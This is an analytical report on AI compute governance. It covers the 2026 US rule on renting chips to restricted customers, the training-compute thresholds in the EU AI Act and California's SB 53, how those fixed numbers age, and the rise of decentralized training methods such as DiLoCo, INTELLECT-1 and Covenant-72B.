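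The amount of computing is the easier of the two to determine. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision, or about twice that at 8 bits. The provider can work this out from the bill. It learns nothing about the model this way, but it can tell a regulator that the customer didn't complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run on those machines.

A provider can judge the type of work by how busy the chips are and how much data they exchange. A conventional training run keeps all the chips busy day and night, with heavy traffic between servers. When a company serves a finished model to the public, activity varies with the time of day its users are active, and separate copies of the model exchange little data. The two are getting harder to tell apart because developers now also train models by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good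 ones, a stage that looks much like serving users. A customer can also deliberately obscure the pattern.

Neither fact identifies the person behind the account, so the provider also needs ownership records. To check what a model can do or what data went into it, the provider would need far more intrusive access or the customer's cooperation. The November rule mainly requires checking identities and adding up capacity, which are the least intrusive checks. The exemption for recommender systems requires more, because an operator can't confirm "exclusive" use from a company register.

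### One customer at several sites

BIS counts together all access across "linked data centers", which are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, a provider could keep 700 H100s for a Chinese customer in one building and 700 in the next without either building exceeding the limit.

Some commercial products fit this description closely. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre sells two data centers 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. If a restricted customer rented 700 H100s in each half of such a pair outside the United States, they would count together as 1,400.

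Ordinary cloud networks are harder to classify. Many providers let a customer use one account at every site and store backups elsewhere, without running one job across all the sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster describe links that share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data. Katten's summary uses "or" instead, which could mean that a backup arrangement alone is enough to join two sites. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

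The rule is also unclear, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, on whether a provider must add together the computing power that separate customers rent. For example, ten unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s from one provider use 15.8 million TPP between them. If the provider must count them together, small companies lose access because of what unrelated companies rent. If it doesn't have to, companies that work together but have no common parent could each stay under the limit while exceeding it together.

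The biggest gap is that one customer can rent from several unrelated providers. A company that wanted 7,500 H100s could rent 750 from each of ten providers, and each would see a customer below the limit. If the customer ran one job across all ten, a prosecutor might argue that the sites had become digitally linked. But a provider can't report rentals elsewhere that it doesn't know about, and its chip supplier knows even less. Splitting the chips this way would slow conventional training but hardly affect running finished models, since each provider could host its own copies.

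BIS might still notice. One chip supplier may sell to several of the providers and find the same name in their customer checks. However, BIS asks suppliers for enough information to verify compliance and doesn't clearly require full customer lists. For the five countries where BIS newly requires a license, National Law Review describes monthly reports on chips that go to US-headquartered companies without a license. These reports list the quantity, TPP and end users of each shipment, so BIS can learn from them where the hardware is but not who rents it later. Otherwise BIS would depend on informants, intelligence, or a model that obviously took more computing power than its developer was supposed to have.

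Banks face the same problem with cash. US banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to a government office, which can compare reports from different banks, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime. BIS could keep a similar register by having providers report restricted customers who rent more than, say, a tenth of the current limit, or 76 H100s. The company that wanted 7,500 chips would then need a hundred providers to avoid every report. At $1.80 per chip-hour, only customers who spend more than about $1.2 million a year would appear in the register. The register would contain commercial secrets, and foreign governments might object to an American list of their cloud companies' customers. It would also depend on providers recognising the same owner behind different company names.

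### First reactions

Lawyers for chip sellers and data centers mostly complained that the rule is hard to apply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect it to be onerous because an operator will have to add up TPP across all its customers and may need to rewrite contracts to get the information. WilmerHale call the limit "notably low" and point out that the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much in a year. That comparison is a bit unfair, since the older quota applied to all the chips a buyer imported and the new limit applies only to what restricted customers use. Katten are less worried about data centers in allied countries, which can still buy American chips for ordinary customers. These firms also sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to stress the difficulties.

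The more serious objection is that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale note that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to control rented computing power. Officials also seem to have disagreed about the rule within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. If a court took WilmerHale's doubts seriously, the license requirement for new shipments would probably be safest, because BIS plainly can control chip exports. The claim that a foreign operator makes a "transfer" when it signs up a new customer looks weaker.

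Anyone can file comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS can amend the rule afterwards, but the rule applies in the meantime, and the deadline for existing rental contracts comes less than a month after the comment period closes.

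## Limits on the training run, and how fixed numbers age

A developer knows how much computation went into its model, wherever the chips were, while a cloud provider knows only what a customer rents from it. A limit on total training computation is further from anything a gamer would reach than any other limit in use. But developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computation, so a limit that looked right in 2023 corresponds to a more capable model in 2026.

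### How to estimate a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for the standard kind of language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model multiplies every weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more per weight.

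Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR reached the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only that part. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting 37 billion weights gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the European limit of 10²⁵.

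Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One model in the Commission's examples took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At half the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The European Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. It counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, whereas the export-control score gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, which leaves it unclear whether integer operations count. Heim advised the EU to write "operations" instead, because a developer might one day train with integers. California's law covers both integer and floating-point operations.

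### What happens above each limit

The EU has two limits. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as "general-purpose" if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

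A provider has to estimate the total before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵. It can argue that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the AI Act but did not change these obligations, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

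California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", anyone who has trained or begun to train a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model that includes its intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the extra duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

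The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost above $100 million for the model. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

The next table shows how long one RTX 5090 gaming card would take to reach each limit, including those in MIRI's proposed treaty, if it sustained 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. That rate is about 38 percent of the card's peak with the more precise sums.

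| Training computation | What the limit triggers | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval under MIRI's proposed treaty | 4 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU duties for general-purpose models | 40 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban under MIRI's proposed treaty | 400 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 4,000 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 40,000 years |

Universities are closer to the lower limits. The 256-chip cluster from earlier sections, running at half speed, would reach 10²³ FLOP in nine days, 10²⁵ in two and a half years and 10²⁶ in 25 years. But the EU's duties begin only when someone supplies a model commercially in Europe, even free of charge, so a model that stays in the laboratory is exempt. The Commission also changed the figure for general-purpose models after a public consultation, because its original examples included small research models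 from academic groups.

Whether a model is covered also depends on its purpose. In one example from the guidelines, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't general-purpose because it can only model weather. The same is true of a chess program. The rule therefore leaves out most of the scientific computing that a limit on clusters would catch.

### What the total includes

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, but a model passes through many stages, and other models may help to train it. The Commission had to decide which computation to count.

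| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| The main training run | yes |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same provider | yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the developer throws away | yes |
| Training older weights that the developer builds into the new model | yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can download | no |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns | no |
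| Training a separate model that scores answers | no |
| Tests and failed experiments | no |
| Answering users after release | no |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The formula above underestimates the computation in this kind of work. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best 10. For each token, writing takes about two operations per weight and training takes about six. The total is 200 units for writing plus 60 for training, or 260, but the formula applied to the 10 chosen answers gives only 60.

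The most debatable exclusion concerns distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher". The EU counts the computation the teacher uses to generate private training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that learning from an existing model can reduce the computation needed by up to 90%. At that saving, a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵, but only the second would exceed the EU limit.

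The exclusion makes sense, though, because if the teacher's training counted, every student of a large model would exceed the limit, even one small enough to run on a phone. The RAISE Act of June 2025 had a more precise rule, which covered a student of a frontier model only if the computing for the student itself cost more than $5 million.

Pistillo and Villalobos also examine "model expansion", in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They put the saving at 20 to 76 percent. They recommend that regulators adjust the total upwards for such techniques. This is sensible in principle, but the regulator would have to choose a correction factor from a wide range, and a company near the limit would dispute it.

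### Modified models

Many small firms and hobbyists never train a model from scratch. They download and adapt an open model, one whose weights the developer has published. The European Commission treats whoever modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would cost about $13 million at the rental price Heim assumed in 2024, $1.80 per H100-hour, with the chips running at half their peak speed.

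If the original model's training compute is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of the relevant EU limit. The lower of the two resulting thresholds is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a gaming card 13 years. A modifier who exceeds the applicable threshold has to document only the changes, but one who does so with a systemic-risk model also takes on the risk duties.

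Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to train it further. The total exceeds the 10²⁵ limit, but the first company's model was below it, and the second company added less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines don't clearly settle who, if anyone, must notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the finished model. California's statute adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run.

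Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning from 15 percent of the original computation, earlier than the Commission's third, because in the data they reviewed it began to raise general performance measurably, by about 2 percent, at 14.4 percent. A 2 percent improvement seems a weak reason to give a small firm the duties of a model provider, so the Commission's threshold looks reasonable for general ability. It is less reassuring for narrow skills, because in the same paper, fine-tuning that used less than a tenth of the original computation clearly improved one family of models at mathematics.

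### Computation spent on the answer

A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it use more computation on each question. The model may reason at length before it replies, or write many replies and choose the best. Neither the EU nor California counts this computation.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer typically improves a model's performance as much as training it with about 100 times the computation. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train might then perform like one that took 10²⁶. In mathematics and coding, where software can check many attempts, using 100,000 to a million times the usual computation per answer is equivalent to training with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. These figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure this tradeoff, and Pistillo and Villalobos say it holds only within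 limits.

The saving disappears if many people use the model. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer, or 2 × 10¹⁷ if it uses a thousand times as much computation. After 500 million of these longer computations, the operator has used the 10²⁶ FLOP that it saved on training. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a group that wants a few hundred very good answers never would. The training total is therefore a poor guide to what a determined small user can get out of a model.

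Answering queries at large scale also takes a lot of hardware. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that if dangerous performance took a lot of computation per answer, it might be possible only on clusters that governments already monitor. A limit on clusters or rentals can cover this use, which a limit on training misses.

### Why the numbers age

Better training methods, data and model designs reduce the computation needed for a given ability every year, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter, Institute for Law and AI, 2025) cites research that found gains equal to a doubling of computation every nine months, or 2.5 times a year. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year from several other estimates.

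If the compute needed to train a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which would take a gaming card about 1,500 years. If the compute falls by a factor of 60 each year, the same ability will need 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in three years, and the card would finish in 67 days.

The next table shows when one card could do the job within a year. An RTX 5090 completes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. The column for 10 times a year uses a middle value chosen for illustration.

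| Computation needed today | 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.5 years | 5.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.0 years | 7.5 years | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11.5 years | 9.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

The fastest rate can't have held for general ability over several years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 60-fold each year, a gamer could have trained an equally capable model in two weeks by the spring of 2026, and nobody has shown anything like that. The high estimates may be right for short periods or particular tasks, or may include the help that new models get from older ones. A rate near the slow end seems more plausible for planning, though AI systems now do part of the research and could speed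 up progress.

Better gaming cards matter much less. The performance score of Nvidia's top card rose 27 percent between 2022 and 2025, or about 11 percent a year. Adding that to the column for 3 times a year shortens the wait for 10²⁶ from 9.6 years to 8.8. The AI Act lists hardware efficiency as a reason to update its limit. Heim argues that cheaper hardware lets more developers afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't make the resulting model more capable.

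Limits on hardware become outdated in the same way, since a cluster's speed multiplied by time is an amount of computation. The US rule of November 2026 lets a restricted customer rent 757 H100s. If methods become three times as efficient each year, three months on those chips in 2029 will achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP now.

### How soon frontier ability reaches home computers

People at home can download a model before they are able to train one themselves. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a few.

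Running a model takes far less memory than training it. An RTX 5090 can train a model with at most 2 billion weights, but to run a finished model, the owner can round each weight to 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. The card can then hold about 50 billion weights and still have some memory left for the computation. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for two models in the Commission's examples, would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one gaming card can run a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk.

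The largest open models don't fit on one such card. Barnett puts their weights at about one terabyte, the memory of 32 such cards. But smaller open models trail the best models fairly closely. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The comparison used benchmarks, and small models often do better on those than in ordinary use, so the real lag is probably longer.

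A limit on training will go on exempting gamers, because no one at home comes near 10²⁵ FLOP. But it can't achieve its other aim, keeping an ability off home computers, once a large developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It therefore makes sense that the EU requires notification before training begins and doesn't exempt open models that pose a systemic risk.

### Raise the limit or lower it?

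About 20 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and a run of that size cost only about $10 million at 2024 prices. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. They warn that the threshold may soon fail to keep it within that range, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In July 2025 they asked the Commission to raise the threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

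Barnett argues for the opposite. If a dangerous model takes less computation every year, a limit meant to prevent it has to come down.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the bar rises as they improve, whereas a treaty against dangerous models aims at a fixed level of ability. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the computation used to train leading models grew four to five times a year up to May 2024. If that growth had continued, a limit that kept pace with it would stand at about 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. A limit tied to a fixed ability would have fallen by a factor of three each year, to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 1.7 billion weights that would run on a phone, took that much computation to train.

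In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Heim and three co-authors recommend the first course, using the limit to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed ability. This is easier because a regulator can see roughly how much computation the leading developers use, while nobody knows how much a dangerous model will need in 2029. But a model as capable as today's best will escape the limit in a few years, which is acceptable only if tests show by then that such a model is safe enough.

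An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the limit by a model's ability instead of a fixed amount of computation. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The amount of computation needed to reach the limit would have fallen without new legislation, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and legislators later dropped the idea.

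Someone has to act to update a fixed number. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens more models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. The Commission had not committed to amending the threshold at that time. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

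### A first filter and its critics

Heim, who later revised his paper with Leonie Koessler, claims that the amount of computation used in training is the best available sign of which models deserve a closer look, but not that it measures danger. A developer knows the amount before training starts, in time to secure the model against theft, and a cloud provider can check it without reading the code. It rises with cost, so small organisations rarely reach the limit. With a given method, a developer can't use much less computation without getting a weaker model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise calls the limit a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

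Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute limits in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that many improvements "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training FLOP, so the limits don't count them. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that a limit rewards companies for getting below it whether or not their models become less dangerous. In his veto of SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked whether a law should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same limit of 10²⁶ operations.

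The critics' case has grown stronger since 2024. Heim and his co-authors accept that the size of the main training run is now less closely linked to a model's ability, which they attribute to reasoning at inference time, synthetic training data and frequent updates. Heim's argument that less computation means a weaker model still holds when two developers use the same methods, but not when one starts from scratch and the other has a good teacher model to train from.

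Yet the proposed replacements have problems too. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, listed on the page for the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, combines many benchmarks into one score for ability. This measures what the law is meant to address more directly, but only once there is a model to test, and Heim notes that a developer can manipulate a benchmark score without changing the model much. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring how widely people use a model. Reach is relevant to bias, which does more harm in a popular product, but it is of little use for assessing a model that one laboratory keeps for itself.

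These measures work better alongside a FLOP limit than in its place. A regulator can use the limit to decide which models to examine first, then use tests to exempt a harmless model above it or regulate a dangerous one below it. The AI Act already allows both corrections, since providers can contest a model's classification and the Commission can designate models below the limit. How well this works depends on whether the Commission has enough staff to test the larger number of models below the limit.

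### Regulating the company instead

A law could also apply to any company above a certain revenue, regardless of whether its models owe their ability to training, distillation or long reasoning. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and better algorithms would not make a $500 million limit outdated. Gamers and universities would remain outside the law.

But a company's revenue is a crude sign of how dangerous its AI is. A supermarket chain with a shopping assistant has far more than $500 million in revenue, while a new AI company can spend billions of its investors' money before it sells anything. A law that tested only revenue would cover the supermarket and miss the AI company, so California's law applies a computation test first.

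A test of spending on AI comes closer to the target, since it leaves out the supermarket and includes the new company, but it also ages. At $1.80 per H100-hour, with chips running at half their peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $101 million, close to the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. If the rental price falls by half, the same run costs about $50 million and is no longer covered by a law that requires both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million. A fixed spending threshold exempts more computation every year, and better algorithms achieve more with that computation. A regulator could avoid this by counting a company's total yearly spending on AI development, which includes experiments and has risen at the leading firms as chips got cheaper.

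SB 53 combines the compute and revenue tests. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it, but the heavier duties apply only if the company's revenue is also above a set level. This spares small firms the cost of a full safety program. It also places fewer obligations on the firms with the smallest safety staffs, even if their models are as capable as anyone's.

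## Training one model at many small sites

Limits on clusters and on rented computing power are based on the assumption that a developer needs thousands of chips in one place, or at a few sites with very fast links between them. Since 2023, researchers have trained single models on small groups of chips on different continents, which exchanged data over ordinary internet connections. These training runs are still far smaller than those of the leading companies. The dispute is about how fast they can grow, and whether a rule based on computing power would still work if they grew.

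### Why training normally needs a fast interconnect

When several groups of chips each train a copy of one model, they normally average their corrections after every batch so that all the copies stay identical. They can't start the next batch until the averaging is finished, and a new batch may come every few hundred milliseconds.

An ordinary internet line is far too slow for this. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about eight days, and the full training run of about 235,000 exchanges would take some 5,000 years. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.2 terabits per second as the top speed of InfiniBand links between servers.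 At that speed the same exchange would take 13 seconds, and a cluster can shorten it further by having many servers handle different parts of the weights at once.

### Exchanging changes every 500 steps

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that the copies don't have to stay identical. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
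2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for about 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin again.

Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.50 and ends it at 0.46, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.43 at four sites. The average change is −0.04, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.46. DiLoCo also adds part of the average changes from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling steadily falls a little further. This worked better than plain averaging in the tests.

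The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 150 million weights across eight sites, which exchanged data 128 times over 64,000 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower score means better text prediction. Ordinary training with the same total computation, and an exchange after every step, reached 15.30. A single machine doing all the work in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saved time and communication, but it improved the model less per operation than sequential training did.

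The method also tolerates bad connections. When each site had a 50 percent chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent.

The method works less well with a large number of sites. Going from eight sites to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This is probably the paper's most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to train a large model on thousands of small machines. Douillard and colleagues also pointed out that their largest model, with 400 million weights, was about a thousand times smaller than the leading models of the time.

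### Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo

The original method needs few exchanges, but each one is large and every site has to wait for it to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that addresses both problems. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travel, and round each change to 4 bits.

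In a simulation of training models with up to 100 billion weights, sites with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second spent 95 percent of their time computing. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to reach that level. Larger models didn't need much faster links, because the computation in each step grows faster than the amount of data to send. But the simulation ignored the links inside each site, and the real training tests used only two sites and models of at most 4 billion weights.

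These speeds are a problem for any rule that identifies a cluster by its link speed. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 100 gigabits per second and MIRI's proposed treaty sets one of 25, both well above what Streaming DiLoCo needs. A legal definition therefore also has to depend on whether the sites are working on the same job, as MIRI's does.

In both versions, a broken or slow site still held up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each site run at its own pace. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later.

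The benefit is greatest on very large systems. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time, even when it could drop broken chips and carry on, compared with 88 percent for training split across eight separate groups. Models trained in the two ways scored about the same on tests, at sizes of up to 9 billion weights. The real experiments ran on thousands of Google's data-center chips, called TPUs, and one experiment mixed two types of TPU in a single run.

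No hobbyist owns a million chips, and Google is interested in the method because of hardware failures and the chance to use older chips, so its results are little evidence of what a network of volunteers could do.

### Training runs over the internet

Startups and volunteers have tried the method on real networks. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s at once, in servers of eight. Thirty independent providers supplied the servers from five countries on three continents. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, and then the servers spent one to seven minutes exchanging their changes to the model. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips were computing 83 percent of the time when the servers were spread across continents and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

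The largest such run by early 2026 trained the model Covenant-72B on servers with at least eight Nvidia B200s each (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with such a server could join, and at least 70 contributors did, though each round used contributions from no more than 20. A checking program tested whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain network coordinated the contributors. The servers trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took 70 seconds to exchange data at upload speeds of 110 megabits per second. To keep the exchange short, each server sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saved what it left out for later rounds.

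The table compares these runs, and a third called Consilience, with models trained in a single cluster. The computation figures use the standard formula of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores in the table.

| Model | Trained | Weights | Tokens | Computation | MMLU score |
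|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | in one cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | 41.7% |
| Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% |
| K2 | in one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.5% |
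| Llama 2 70B | in one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the first of these internet runs to perform about as well as conventional models of its size, though it scored lower than Llama 2 70B on some tests. The two models were also trained on different data, so their scores don't show the effect of the training method alone. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and wasn't the best model even then.

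Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 1/200 of California's limit of 10²⁶ and 1/20 of the EU's limit of 10²⁵. That is above the 10²³ at which the EU normally treats a language model as general-purpose. It is also well above the 10²² at which MIRI's treaty would require approval, and about half of the 10²⁴ at which the treaty would ban training. Each contributor's server would have been a covered cluster under the treaty.

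Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites. Much of the work is generating answers, so a contributor can download the weights, generate answers for a while and send back only text. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training an existing model of 32 billion weights this way. Contributors generated the answers on a variety of hardware, and trusted central machines updated the weights. Epoch AI reports that the contributors supplied four times as much computing power as the central machines.

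Prime Intellect's researchers found that INTELLECT-2 improved on the model they started from. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than that model, though they can't say whether the distributed training was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

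### Why gaming cards play a small part

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both trained on data-center chips. Consilience almost certainly needed them too, since training a full copy of a 40-billion-weight model takes about 640 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bytes per weight.

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites but not the memory each site needs, because every site trains a complete copy of the model. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, that takes about 1,150 gigabytes, or the memory of 36 RTX 5090s. The slow links between the cards would delay training within each site.

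The answer-writing in INTELLECT-2 was better suited to consumer cards. Jaghouar and colleagues say it can run on them, and a model needs much less memory to write answers than to train. Even so, 32 billion weights at 16 bits take 64 gigabytes, so a contributor would need at least three RTX 5090s. Rounding the weights to fit on one card wouldn't have helped, because the project's checks were designed to detect that.

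Another approach is to give each machine only a few layers of the model. The machine processes the data and passes the result to whichever machine has the next layers. Since no machine holds the whole model, a card with little memory can take part, but the machines have to communicate constantly. Pluralis Research, another startup, compresses the data passed between layers by up to 100 times. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has trained a model of 8 billion weights this way and another of 7.5 billion with volunteers. If gaming cards ever contribute seriously to training large models, they will probably do so through a method like this one.

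### How far it could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest conventional runs were 1,000 times bigger but were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that it will, because someone would have to assemble the chips. It used two earlier networks as a guide to how many people might contribute:

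- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for simulations of proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center drawing about a gigawatt, which could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes from these that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but won't reach the frontier this decade.

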